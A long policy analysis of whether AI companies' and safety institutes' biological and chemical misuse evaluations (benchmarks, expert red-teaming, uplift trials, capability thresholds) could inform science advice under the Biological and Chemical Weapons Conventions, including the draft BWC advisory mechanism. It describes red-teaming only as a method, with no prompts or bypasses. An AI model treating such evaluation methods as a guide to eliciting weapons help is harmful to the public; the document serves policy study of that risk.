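# AI capability evaluations as evidence for the science advisers of the biological and chemical weapons treaties

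## The two weapons treaties, their science advice and AI capability evaluations

Nearly every country has given up biological and chemical weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The BWC entered into force in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. The CWC followed in 1997. The CWC has 193 States Parties, the countries that have joined it. The BWC had 189 in September 2025 according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), though *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the number at 190.

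Both treaties require their States Parties to take account of changes in biology and chemistry. The CWC has had a standing board of scientists for this purpose since 1998. The BWC has no such body, and its States Parties are still negotiating over one. AI companies and AI safety institutes, which are government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, have begun to test whether advanced AI models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Could the results help the treaties' science advisers judge which developments threaten the prohibitions?

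### Bans on purposes

Neither treaty works by banning a list of substances. In Article I of the BWC, States Parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the type and the amount. "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as a vaccine does. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces the article in *Biological Weapons Convention*.

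The CWC also defines weapons by their purpose. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), counts all toxic chemicals, and the precursors used to make them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only while the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

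This rule, which is in both treaties, is called the general purpose criterion. Under it, the same substance can be lawful or a weapon depending on its purpose. A government may hold tear gas for its police, but as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, the gas becomes a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare. Chlorine has many civilian uses, but it is a chemical weapon if somebody releases it to harm people. *What is a chemical weapon?*, on the disarmament website The Trench, attributes the choice of this rule to the wish to cover toxic chemicals that nobody has developed yet.

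The BWC's States Parties have read their treaty just as broadly. At their Review Conferences, held about every five years to examine how the treaty is working, they have agreed that Article I covers artificially created or altered agents as well as natural ones. UNODA's *Science and technology* reproduces their further understanding that the article also covers new work in biology and in any other science that bears on the treaty. The BWC therefore already bans a virus designed for hostile use with the help of an AI model.

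Because the treaties ban purposes, a new weapon is illegal on the day somebody invents it, but scientific advice is still needed to work out what to look for. A laboratory sample does not reveal intentions, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapons agent. Officials who license exports, draft national laws or plan inspections therefore need some idea of which new techniques could serve a prohibited purpose and how easily.

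The CWC also has a more specific need, because it uses lists for verification, the process of checking that States Parties comply with the treaty. Its three Schedules name the chemicals and precursors on which the OPCW concentrates this work. The OPCW stresses in a guide that the Schedules do not define chemical weapons. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), the drafters chose the entries by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial utility. A new chemical has no history of use and no market, so it can be a weapon under Article II from the start without appearing in any of the Schedules.

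Article XII of the BWC, which UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* quotes, requires a review to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". Article VIII of the CWC has a nearly identical clause, as The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* recounts. These developments include beneficial ones, so an adviser should also report better vaccines, diagnosis and detection equipment.

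### Unequal institutions

The two treaties share a rule but differ in almost everything around it. As a crude measure of the difference, Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025) note in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* that the text of the BWC takes up less than four pages and the CWC's takes up 167. They write as science officers of the OPCW, so their praise for the CWC needs some discounting, but the contrast is not in dispute.

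The CWC has a permanent organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, whose staff form its Technical Secretariat. States Parties declare relevant chemicals and facilities, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. In July 2023 the OPCW verified the destruction of the last chemical weapon in States Parties' declared stockpiles, bringing the total destroyed over 26 years to more than 72,000 metric tonnes.

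The treaty also requires the OPCW's Director-General to set up a Scientific Advisory Board, and Clapham and Hotchkiss describe the CWC as the only disarmament treaty with such a requirement. According to the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board*, the board has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity for up to two consecutive three-year terms. They are independent in the sense that they do not speak for their governments, but many of them work for governments. The membership list of January 2023 included scientists from defence laboratories in Sweden, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. The list also included experts from the United States, Russia, China and Iran, which matters for advice that all States Parties are supposed to accept.

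The board reports to the Director-General, who passes its reports to the OPCW's Executive Council with a response. Every five years the board also writes a long report for the CWC's Review Conference. The most recent, from February 2023, contained 45 recommendations. When a subject needs more expertise than its 25 members have, the board can form a temporary working group, which can include outside specialists. It formed one on AI, which reported in March 2026.

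The BWC has no implementing organisation. Its States Parties fund an Implementation Support Unit, which dates from 2006 and sits in the Geneva branch of UNODA. The 2022 Review Conference decided to enlarge the unit from three staff to four. The staff run meetings, promote membership and collect annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, in which governments describe such things as their biodefence programmes and unusual disease outbreaks. As of September 2025, the most States Parties to report in a single year was 113, so a large minority did not report even in the best year.

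No inspector checks those reports. A State Party that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate. From the 1990s, negotiators worked on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks halted in 2001. Richard Guthrie recalls this history in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the current negotiations. He grants that people often call the BWC weak because it lacks institutions and verification, but he credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading over the past half-century as many had feared they would.

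The BWC also has no standing body to provide scientific advice, so a government that wants to know what a new technique means for the treaty has to rely largely on its own experts or on what other delegations present. CBW Events notes that a number of delegations in Geneva have just one person available most of the time. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), from Pugwash, a long-standing movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, lists an institution, a verification regime and a capacity to review science as essential for the treaty. The CWC has all three. A Working Group of all BWC States Parties is negotiating a science advisory mechanism by consensus, and the next Review Conference is due in 2027.

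### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or can help a person do. The term covers very different exercises. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Those methods suit general chatbots best, and specialised biological software needs a fourth kind of assessment.

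Benchmarks, the cheapest kind of evaluation, are knowledge tests in which evaluators give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the answers, usually by machine. Every model gets the same set, so the scores can be used to compare models with each other and over time, which is their purpose according to Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The questions themselves can be sensitive. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats that could not be released until it had been reviewed for information hazards, meaning harm that could come from publishing true information. The larger weakness of benchmarks is that correct answers are only indirect evidence of what could be achieved in a laboratory.

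In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as an ill-intentioned user might and judge whether its replies would be of real help. Unlike a fixed test, specialists can follow up a vague answer, try another angle, and notice an error that a layperson would miss and repeat in the laboratory. However, the finding rests on the judgement of a few people, and another team might reach a different one.

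Controlled trials assign participants at random to work with or without an AI model and compare how well they do. Some trials ask only for written plans, while others take place in a "wet lab", a laboratory where participants handle real biological materials. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, are funding a large trial to learn whether AI systems can help non-experts carry out expert-level biological tasks. Trials of this kind give the most direct evidence of whether AI would help someone make a weapon, but they are slow, and no responsible organiser can ask participants to make one. Participants work on harmless substitute tasks instead, and someone then has to argue that these are similar enough to weapons work.

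Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. Assessors look at what a tool can predict or design and how somebody could misuse that. Questioning it like a chatbot would make little sense, and a trial with novices may miss what it adds because its typical user is a trained scientist. The results tend to be ratings across many tools. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report of the same name, Fattahi (2026) cites a finding that 23 per cent of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. This percentage does not measure how much better anybody would do with one of those tools.

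### Uplift and thresholds

Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better people perform a task with a model than with some stated alternative. In an invented example, forty volunteers without laboratory training attempt a harmless exercise. Twenty may use only the internet, and four of them (20 per cent) succeed. The other twenty may also use an AI model, and seven (35 per cent) succeed. The uplift over the internet alone is 15 percentage points.

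Uplift depends as much on the alternative as on the model. If nine out of twenty volunteers would have succeeded with a patient human tutor, the same model's uplift over a tutor is minus 10 points. Reporting the result as a ratio can also make it sound much larger, since 35 per cent is 15 points more than 20 per cent but also 1.75 times as much. In groups this small, the gap may be due to chance. If the model made no difference and the same eleven people were going to succeed anyway, a random split would still put seven or more of them in the group with the model about one time in four.

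Companies attach consequences to such findings through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. A company might, for example, promise stronger protections for any model that gives substantial help to a person with no training in biology. In practice, developers often add safeguards because they are unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, whose summary barnoldlaw (2026) reproduces, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would assist novices. An outsider who sees only the new safeguards therefore cannot tell whether the company measured a large uplift or its tests were too weak to rule one out.

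### What an adviser asks and what an evaluator asks

An AI capability evaluation measures what one version of one model adds compared with one alternative. An adviser to one of the treaties asks whether a change in science or technology affects a prohibition, for instance by making a banned weapon easier to produce or harder to detect. Such a change may take years and involves many models, along with laboratory equipment and the people who use both.

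If the invented trial above were real and large enough to trust, the evaluator would have little left to do. The uplift over the internet would be 15 points, and the company could decide whether that crosses its threshold. The adviser would still have to work out whether the exercise resembles any step a person must complete to obtain a weapon. The adviser would also need to know whether the result matters for governments, which are the parties to the treaties and can employ trained scientists, or only for amateurs. Amateurs matter under the BWC because Article IV obliges each State Party to prevent anyone on its territory from developing or producing biological weapons. But a finding about novices bears mainly on that duty and is much weaker evidence about whether a state could run a secret programme.

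An uplift figure can support treaty advice only with a further argument that it is relevant. The advisers would also need reasons to trust the figure, which may come from the company selling the model or from another country's government. It would have to reach them through a recognised channel while it still described the models in use.

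## Three views on using AI evaluations in treaty science advice

People who work on the treaties or on testing AI models tend towards one of three views. Some want evaluators to report regularly to the advisers, because tests are the most direct evidence of how much a model could contribute to misuse. Others want the advisers to make or commission their own assessments and treat developers' results as one source among several. The most restrictive view is that advice should rest on published science and whatever States Parties choose to submit, because test results from companies and national institutes would bring commercial and political interests into the advice.

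Only the view favouring in-house assessment has a clear supporter inside a treaty body, the temporary working group on AI that the OPCW's Director-General established under the Scientific Advisory Board. The other two views are inferences from statements on related questions, and the people who made those statements might well reject those views.

### Regular reports from the people who run the tests

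The argument for regular reports starts from a shortage of other evidence. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 scientific academies, brought 38 people from 32 countries to Trieste to simulate a BWC science advisory body's meeting on AI. The resulting report, *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), notes that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. It also criticizes "much hype" about both risks and benefits. Advisers who wait for real cases are waiting for what the treaty exists to prevent, and until one occurs, most of what they hear is opinion. A test at least records what happened when a model, or a person using one, attempted a task.

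People who run tests can also explain results that would mislead an outsider. SecureBio, a non-profit evaluator, reports in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their providers have made them refuse risky biology tasks. The leading models are still improving on the tasks they do answer. An adviser who saw only a falling total score might conclude that the danger had receded. Results for every generation, with refusals counted separately, would prevent that mistake. SecureBio wrote the paper for policymakers in the United States, not for the treaty bodies, and urges the country to build up its capacity for such testing.

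The pace of AI development is another reason to want regular reports. In *Panelists' Recommendations* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), panellist Cassidy Nelson contrasts AI models that change in weeks with diplomatic cycles that take years. She wants the proposed BWC advisory mechanism to take AI and the life sciences as its first broad theme, so that States Parties do not spend another year choosing one. Sana Zakaria, a RAND researcher on the same panel, asks that the mechanism's findings on subjects such as AI-enabled biological design reach States Parties promptly and transparently. Neither mentions developers' test results, but receiving those results regularly would serve both requests.

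The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, comes closest to holding this view. It and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, have set up a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The project overview, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), describes evaluations as part of the evidence that organisations and governments rely on "to assess risk and guide policy". NTI's announcement of the group adds that developers use the findings to decide whether to strengthen safeguards or restrict access. If governments and companies already act on these results, advisers who serve some 190 countries would seem to have at least as good a reason to see them. This is an inference, since the overview does not mention treaty advisers.

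NTI's group also plans a common reporting template, which would record what evaluators tested and how, what remains uncertain, and which decision the result should inform. Regular reports to advisers would need a similar template. According to the overview, for example, a score can change when evaluators set a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", and they do not always report which setting they used. An adviser comparing two such scores could wrongly conclude that the model had changed when only the setting had.

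The same overview includes a sentence that counts against calling evaluations direct evidence of risk: "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." To get from a score to a change in risk, NTI wants a description of who the attacker is and how the harm would come about, and then evidence that the model removes an obstacle on that path or makes the harm worse. Evaluations are therefore direct evidence only of a model's contribution to a task, and somebody else has to judge how much the task would help a weapons programme. Supporters of regular reports can accept this, because evaluations can still inform an assessment of risk, much as blood tests inform a diagnosis.

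*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that RAND and NTI held in Paris in February 2025 for biosecurity experts and AI developers. According to RAND's summary, participants identified a need for shared methods of measuring AI's effect on biosecurity and for ways to exchange information while protecting privacy. They also proposed focal points for cooperation through bodies such as the World Health Organization and UN institutes. A focal point could receive test results, although the workshop dealt with biosecurity in general, not advice to the treaties.

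An informal version also exists. UNIDIR (2026) describes an August 2026 event alongside the BWC negotiations where speakers presented a RAND index that grades the risk of biological AI tools. The index is meant to flag dangerous capabilities early without blanket restrictions on research. But a side event reaches only its attendees, and nobody is obliged to return with an update when the tools change, so advisers who wanted to track trends would need a standing arrangement.

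### Assessments of the advisers' own

Whoever designs a test chooses the user, the task and the alternative to compare with. A company makes those choices to inform its own decisions, usually about whether and how to release a model. It has little reason to ask whether automated laboratories would leave treaty inspectors with fewer signs to look for, but the OPCW has strong reason to. The OPCW's AI working group warns in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that remote access and less need for human skill could alter the traditional indicators of chemical weapons activity.

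The working group recommends that the OPCW continue its own assessments of AI, build internal capability to evaluate automated laboratories, and stay in regular contact with their developers. The group does not specify in its recommendations how much weight an AI company's misuse tests deserve. Its support for both in-house assessment and regular contact suggests that such tests should be one input among several, but this is an inference. The group also concludes that no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient, which applies to its own report too.

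Advisers who set their own questions can also cover more than misuse. The breakout groups in Trieste discussed four questions: how AI might help or harm international cooperation under the BWC, and how it might help or harm security. A developer's misuse tests mainly help answer the question about harm to security, and only part of it. Participants also worried that concern about AI could distract from traditional biological threats, which may offer an easier path to a weapon. An adviser would need evidence about both to compare them, and tests of AI models provide evidence only about AI.

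Fairness is another argument in the case of the BWC. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations, points out that the treaty has relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions by national delegations. It wants a dedicated body that gives timely insights to all States Parties, whatever scientific resources they have at home. Its argument concerns science advice in general, but seems stronger for AI, because a few countries have the leading companies and the institutes that test their models. A government with neither must take other countries' results on trust or do without them. Helping to choose the advisers and their topics would give it some say over what they examine.

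The Trieste participants wanted a continuous review of AI, possibly as a standing agenda item for a future advisory body. They thought such a body could consult AI scientists and companies from all regions and report on what the technology can do. They made no formal recommendations, so these views show only what they thought they would need in the advisers' position. The organisers went a little further in a separate account of the exercise, in which the InterAcademy Partnership says such a mechanism could provide "independent, expert-driven analyses".

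How independent those analyses would be depends on whether "assessment" means that experts read the available evidence and reach their own judgement, or that they run tests. The options the OPCW working group lists for general monitoring (assessments by staff, meetings of experts, focus groups of the Scientific Advisory Board) would mostly produce the first kind. A panel can reach its own judgement this way without testing any models, but it then depends on other people's tests for its facts about capability, so much of its evidence would not be independent.

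Testing is far more demanding. The advisers would need specialist staff, computing power, a safe place to keep sensitive questions and access to the models. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, only the company can provide a version without the usual safeguards, so the advisers would need its cooperation even for their own tests. The OPCW could perhaps develop the capacity to run tests. Its working group recommends hiring data scientists and software engineers, though chiefly so that the organisation can use AI in its own work. The BWC's support unit, which has at most four staff, could not develop that capacity.

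The obvious compromise is for the advisers to write the question and commission an outside laboratory or research group to run the test. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a role for non-governmental organisations in supplying independent analysis and practical tools to States Parties, which suggests that the advisers would find willing contractors. The Trieste participants had a looser idea, "sandboxes" shared between organisations, where people could try out AI tools and evaluate their predictive power. They mostly had beneficial uses in mind, but the sandboxes might also let scientists from countries without an AI industry see for themselves what a tool does.

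The OPCW has already had contact with developers, having met experts from IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture in April 2024. Kiyaei and Roul (2025) recall that meeting in *Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a statement for a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and ask the OPCW to encourage transparent sharing of AI tools and findings relevant to compliance with the treaty. Their request concerns research in general and would not by itself bring a company's misuse tests to the board.

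### Published science and what States Parties submit

One large advantage of limiting advisers to published work and national submissions is that every State Party could see the same evidence. If a paper gives its methods, scientists in any country can look for mistakes and report any they find. If advisers relied on a confidential test, most governments would have to accept a conclusion they could not examine, and a government that disliked the conclusion would have an easy reason to dismiss it.

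National submissions can be scientifically weak, but a State Party is accountable for each one. Other delegations know which state submitted a document and can question its authors in person. A company has no seat at these meetings and no obligations under the treaty. It may want its model to look safe enough to sell or powerful enough to impress investors, and the same test result can serve either purpose. Government institutes have different interests. If one country's institute reported that a rival country's model gave dangerous help with biology, the rival would have grounds to suspect that a trade dispute had motivated the report, even if the finding was accurate. Advisers who took up the report would then be drawn into the dispute between the two countries.

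This view is inferred from concerns that negotiators have raised about other matters, and no organisation or government can be named here as holding it. An early example is a clause in a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which conducted the talks on a BWC protocol that halted in 2001. Under the clause, the planned treaty organisation could consider only information sources that were "objective, unbiased, legal" and did not violate the sovereignty of States Parties. The clause was in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed. It concerned the work of an organisation that was never created, not science advice, but an AI company's report on its own product would have been hard to present as unbiased.

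Similar concerns arose on 18 August 2026, when the BWC Working Group discussed whether the mechanism's experts should declare conflicts of interest (United Nations, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, automatic transcript). France wanted the text to state the experts' independence because the debates might otherwise become politicised. The Brazilian chair asked what would happen if an expert hid a shareholding in a big biological company. India recalled that conflicts of interest had caused concern under other treaties, including the CWC, and preferred a voluntary declaration. Russia saw no need for the paragraph and feared that unfounded accusations could be used to block experts' work.

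These delegations were discussing people, not AI test results, so their statements do not commit them to excluding such results. In the same debate, the United States argued that advisers with relevant experience will often have interests to declare, and that disclosure allows others to judge their advice in context. The same reasoning could support admitting test results if the reports stated who ran the test, who paid for it and who sells the model.

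Evaluators already accept part of the restriction. Participants in NTI's working group may discuss only lawfully public information, and they may not share exact prompts or ways around a model's safeguards. NTI adopted these rules to protect confidential material and to avoid helping anyone misuse a model, not because of a view about treaty advice. Still, when evaluators from China and the United States meet, they work from the published record, as the advisers would under this view.

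The rule's weak point is the word "published", because AI companies put many of their own test results online without outside scientific review. The rule would exclude very little if those results counted as published science, but if only peer-reviewed papers counted, advisers could spend much of their time reading about models that people have stopped using. National submissions are a similar weakness, because a government is free to submit results from a company or its own institute and will tend to choose the ones that suit it. The rule would still reliably put a government or a publisher between the evaluator and the advisers. Its supporters could reasonably say that this is the purpose, since somebody other than the company would then have vouched for the material.

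### What the disagreement turns on

The three positions partly overlap. The OPCW's board could receive regular reports and also make its own assessments. Someone might favour in-house assessment for the CWC, which has an organisation to carry it out, but accept published work for the BWC. Most of the remaining disagreement depends on three points.

The choice among the three views depends partly on whether the tests produce evidence relevant to the treaties' prohibitions. If advisers could learn from a trial with novices what had changed for a prohibition, regular reports would be enough, and a second round of testing would mostly repeat the first. If the result applies only to one model and one kind of user, the advisers need at least their own analysis to use it. If even good analysis cannot connect the result to a prohibition, the advisers lose very little by leaving company tests out.

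Another question is whether the results can be both trusted and shared, since these requirements conflict. The most thorough test may depend on confidential access to a model and on questions that nobody should publish, which prevents scientists in other countries from checking it. The case for excluding such tests would be much weaker if outsiders could verify them without seeing the dangerous details. Otherwise, even an accurate result may be of little use to a body that advises every State Party.

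The last is whether results can arrive by a usable route in time. Delay is a problem for all three positions. The OPCW's AI working group reported more than a year after it began work, and journals and national submissions also involve delays. Regular reports from evaluators look like the fastest way to inform the advisers, but the advisers still have to pass on what they learn. In the August debate, the United Kingdom objected that holding five annual reports for a Review Conference would seriously undermine the value of the mechanism's advice. Monthly reports from evaluators would help little if advisers could pass on the findings only once every five years.

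## The science advisory mechanism proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention

The body whose proposed rules the United Kingdom objected to does not exist yet. At the end of 2022, the BWC's Ninth Review Conference decided "to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" that would review relevant science and technology and advise States Parties. This committed them to work on a mechanism, but not to establish one. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the decision, which is in paragraph 19 of the second part of the conference's final document. Paragraph 18 uses the same wording for a second mechanism, which would promote cooperation in peaceful biology under Article X of the treaty.

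The conference left the details of both mechanisms to the Working Group. It gave the group 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025, a deadline the group missed. A finished report would go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, or to an earlier special conference if States Parties request one, and that conference would decide whether to establish the mechanisms. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, recalled in August 2026 that delegations had come close to establishing both there but in the end were not ready to (automatic transcript of the closing meeting, United Nations).

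### Why there would be two bodies

The draft divides the new body into a large Review Group, in which every State Party may have an expert, and a Reporting Committee of at most 25 members. This combines two options from the debate over who should sit in the body. A small board like the OPCW's could draft technical advice efficiently, but most States Parties would have no expert on it. A body open to all would include them, but nearly 190 experts would struggle to write a report together.

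The October 2025 draft tasks the Review Group with ensuring "the inclusive character of the overall advisory process", while the committee's members are to serve as independent experts. The hybrid probably prevailed because of this division of labour. The Working Group decides by consensus, so States Parties with few scientists could have blocked a board that left them out, and those that mainly wanted expert judgement could have blocked a body that looked like another diplomatic meeting. The drawback is that most advice has to pass through two bodies before it reaches a government.

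### From a topic to a report

The Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, issued the October draft, and delegations changed parts of it during 2026. The latest version, Rev.7, went out on 27 August 2026. Delegations mark text green once they have agreed to it in a formal meeting and yellow if they have agreed to it only in informal talks. Disputed wording stays in square brackets.

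Under the October draft, the Review Conference chooses broad themes by consensus. The annual Meeting of States Parties may then assign specific topics within a theme, and the advisers can also propose topics. On 18 August 2026, Meyer read out a differently worded version, in which the Review Group would discuss topics from the Review Conference "as well as any additional topic approved by" States Parties, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Russia withheld its agreement that day, but delegations agreed a paragraph on the group's topics on 21 August.

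The Review Group would meet for four days a year. Each State Party could nominate one expert, who would serve in an individual capacity. The group would make a first, general assessment of each topic and write an annual review, adopted by consensus, that also records minority views.

The Reporting Committee would then take up the same topics. It would hold two three-day meetings each year and produce a report with findings and recommendations, again by consensus and with any minority views. The Review Conference would appoint its members from States Parties' nominees. The October draft calls for "eminent persons" from research institutions, universities, biological industry companies, and defence and military organisations. AI companies are not on that list, but a biologist who works for one might still qualify, because the selection criteria include publications and experience.

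In February 2026, delegations grew more supportive of a procedure for choosing the committee in which the mechanism's chair would consult States Parties and compile a list of members for the Review Conference to adopt as a package. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that this would require appointing the chair before the mechanism existed. A one-off arrangement for the first round could solve this. On 21 August, delegations agreed that States Parties could meet informally to replace a committee member who leaves early, which saves the cost of a formal meeting.

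The mechanism could use a temporary working group to study a subject in more depth. The October draft limits such a group to 15 members, one assigned topic and a fixed period. The mechanism's chair proposes the group to States Parties under a written silence procedure, so it goes ahead unless one of them objects. The group also needs enough money from regular or voluntary contributions. In February delegations agreed on 60 days' notice before a new group meets, which its members may shorten for an urgent matter. An earlier draft had allowed for an "emergency meeting", but that would have opened a debate about what counts as an emergency.

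The BWC's support unit would organise the mechanism's work. The October draft adds three full-time posts to the unit for this, which would nearly double its staff. In February 2026 delegations agreed a more general paragraph on enlarging the unit but left the number of new posts blank.

The table shows the status of the main provisions at the end of the August session, based on CBW Events' accounts and the transcripts.

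| Provision | Status on 21 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting Committee of up to 25 members | Agreed in February |
| Meetings in person in Geneva, plus informal online meetings of the committee | Agreed on 18 August |
| Annual reports to States Parties through the Review Group, with a five-year compilation for the Review Conference | Agreed on 19 August |
| Temporary working groups "for a specific time" | Agreed on 20 August |
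| Review Group's topics; replacement of committee members | Agreed on 21 August |
| Appointment of the chair and two vice-chairs | Mostly agreed, with two passages in brackets |
| Geographical and gender balance | Disputed |
| Statements of conflicts of interest | Disputed on 18 August, with no agreement reported since |
| The words "by consensus" in several paragraphs | Set aside for later |
| Powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties | Set aside for later |

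Even the agreed provisions are provisional, because no State Party has to stand by them if the document as a whole is not adopted.

### Outside experts, evidence and AI

The temporary working groups would be the part of the mechanism most open to outsiders. They may include experts from outside the mechanism who are citizens of States Parties, and a group's chair may also invite specialists from "academia, research institutions, industry and other relevant organizations" to take part in meetings. Under the October draft, someone who tests models for an AI company or an AI safety institute could therefore present results to a temporary working group on AI, if one were set up.

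Access to the two standing bodies would be harder. They would meet in private, and most observers would need advance written approval from the mechanism's chair. Admitted observers could submit written views. A State Party with no expert in the Review Group could send an observer on seven days' notice. In February delegations also discussed a rule that every observer must be a citizen of a State Party. Australia noted that some observers would come from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and other delegations questioned whether the BWC should dictate the nationality of another organisation's expert. Delegations did not settle the point that day. The rule would exclude few people, because nearly every country has joined the treaty.

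The October draft has no rule on which sources advisers may use or how they should weigh them, so a company's test results are neither invited nor excluded. The advisers could not demand information from a government or a company. The draft sets aside no money for commissioning tests, although a combination of regular and voluntary contributions could pay for "additional activities".

The draft's confidentiality provisions are also limited. Experts may have to give assurances of confidentiality, and the code of conduct forbids them to use what they learn for purposes contrary to the treaty. But the rule titled "Confidentiality" requires only that sessions be closed. The draft has no procedure for receiving, storing or returning sensitive documents, and the support unit may post the mechanism's findings online. An evaluator with results that are unsafe to publish would have little reason to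 share them under these rules.

The October draft's annex on the mechanism covers "scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", which is broad enough to include AI, but it does not name AI. The advisers' tasks include reporting on developments that could pose a significant risk of use for prohibited purposes. CBW Events reports no proposal at the August 2026 session to add AI by name. Opening that session, Meyer referred to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He noted opportunities for medicine and warned of "new security challenges".

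Leaving AI out avoids a list of technologies that would soon be out of date, but it also means that somebody has to put AI on the agenda. If themes require consensus, a single State Party could prevent that. In the version that Meyer read out on 18 August, the mechanism would monitor developments and report on them to States Parties "upon their request". Read strictly, that phrase would stop the advisers from reporting on AI unless States Parties asked.

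The InterAcademy Partnership's exercise in Trieste is the closest thing to a trial of such a body, but some of what its participants asked for does not fit the draft well. They wanted continuous review of AI, which would be hard to carry out through assigned topics and temporary groups. They also wanted contact with AI companies, which would be limited because the draft explicitly provides for inviting industry specialists only to the temporary groups. The exercise ended without formal recommendations, so it did not test the hardest part of the job, which is agreeing on them. The Reporting Committee would have to do that every year.

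### Consensus

In February some delegations wanted every part of the mechanism to report by consensus. Many of them accepted that such a report could set out the experts' differing views, which the October draft already allows. Meyer was among those who recognised that a scientific finding differs from a political decision. Others worried that detailed rules on reporting would hinder the experts.

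CBW Events attributes part of the difficulty to inexperience. Before the 2022 conference, several people and organisations had worked to teach diplomats how science advice works, but by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of the people in the room had received that training. Many delegates, in this account, imagine that officials ask experts a question, receive an answer and act on it. In practice, the wording of the question influences the answer, and the experts may know something important that nobody thought to ask about. If the rules give them no way to raise it, the advice can fail even when every expert does the job well.

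By August the argument had narrowed to the words "by consensus", which appear in several paragraphs. Some delegates had wanted to delete them from the sentence on how the Review Conference chooses themes, arguing that the Working Group should not tell the conference how to operate. The deletion might change little, since Review Conferences look for consensus anyway. Meyer dealt with the dispute by postponing it and seeking agreement on the rest of a paragraph without the two words. Delegates agreed on the paragraph about renewing the mechanism's mandate this way, and on two more on 21 August.

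On 18 August Russia used its agreement as leverage, declining to turn several yellow passages on the science mechanism green until other delegations did the same for paragraph 16 in Annex I, a different part of the document. Russia had stated no objection to most of the passages, which covered matters such as the choice of the mechanism's chair and a reserve list of up to ten experts. In the February draft, paragraph 16 was about measures for verifying compliance with the treaty, perhaps the most contentious subject in the BWC.

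In September 2025, the United States proposed using AI to verify governments' compliance with the BWC. The science mechanism would have a different task, which is to study AI as one development among many.

### The annual meeting and its reports

Delegations also disagree about who should direct the mechanism between Review Conferences. The October draft lets the annual Meeting of States Parties assign topics, appoint the mechanism's chair in most years and manage its budget. Some delegations want to reserve such powers for the Review Conference. Others fear that a mechanism that depends on a conference held every five years could not respond to events.

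They also asked what would happen if a Review Conference failed to agree on one of its tasks, such as appointing the experts. This happened in 2016, when the conference could not agree on a programme of work and passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. The annual meetings also depend on a Review Conference decision. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the 2022 decision provided for three days of meetings a year, only from 2023 to 2026. Delegations broadly agree that the meetings should continue, but have not agreed on what the meetings may decide.

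On 18 August, a version of the same dispute arose over reports, and a misunderstanding made it worse. Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets around the words "for consideration by the Review Conference". South Korea, France and Panama thought this would delete the words, but removing the brackets made the words part of the agreed text. The annual reports would then have gone to a conference that meets every five years. The United States proposed a separate annual report to the Meeting of States Parties, and the United Kingdom, France and Germany supported this. Panama argued that States Parties would never wait five years to approve cooperation projects, and that they should not have to wait that long for scientific news either.

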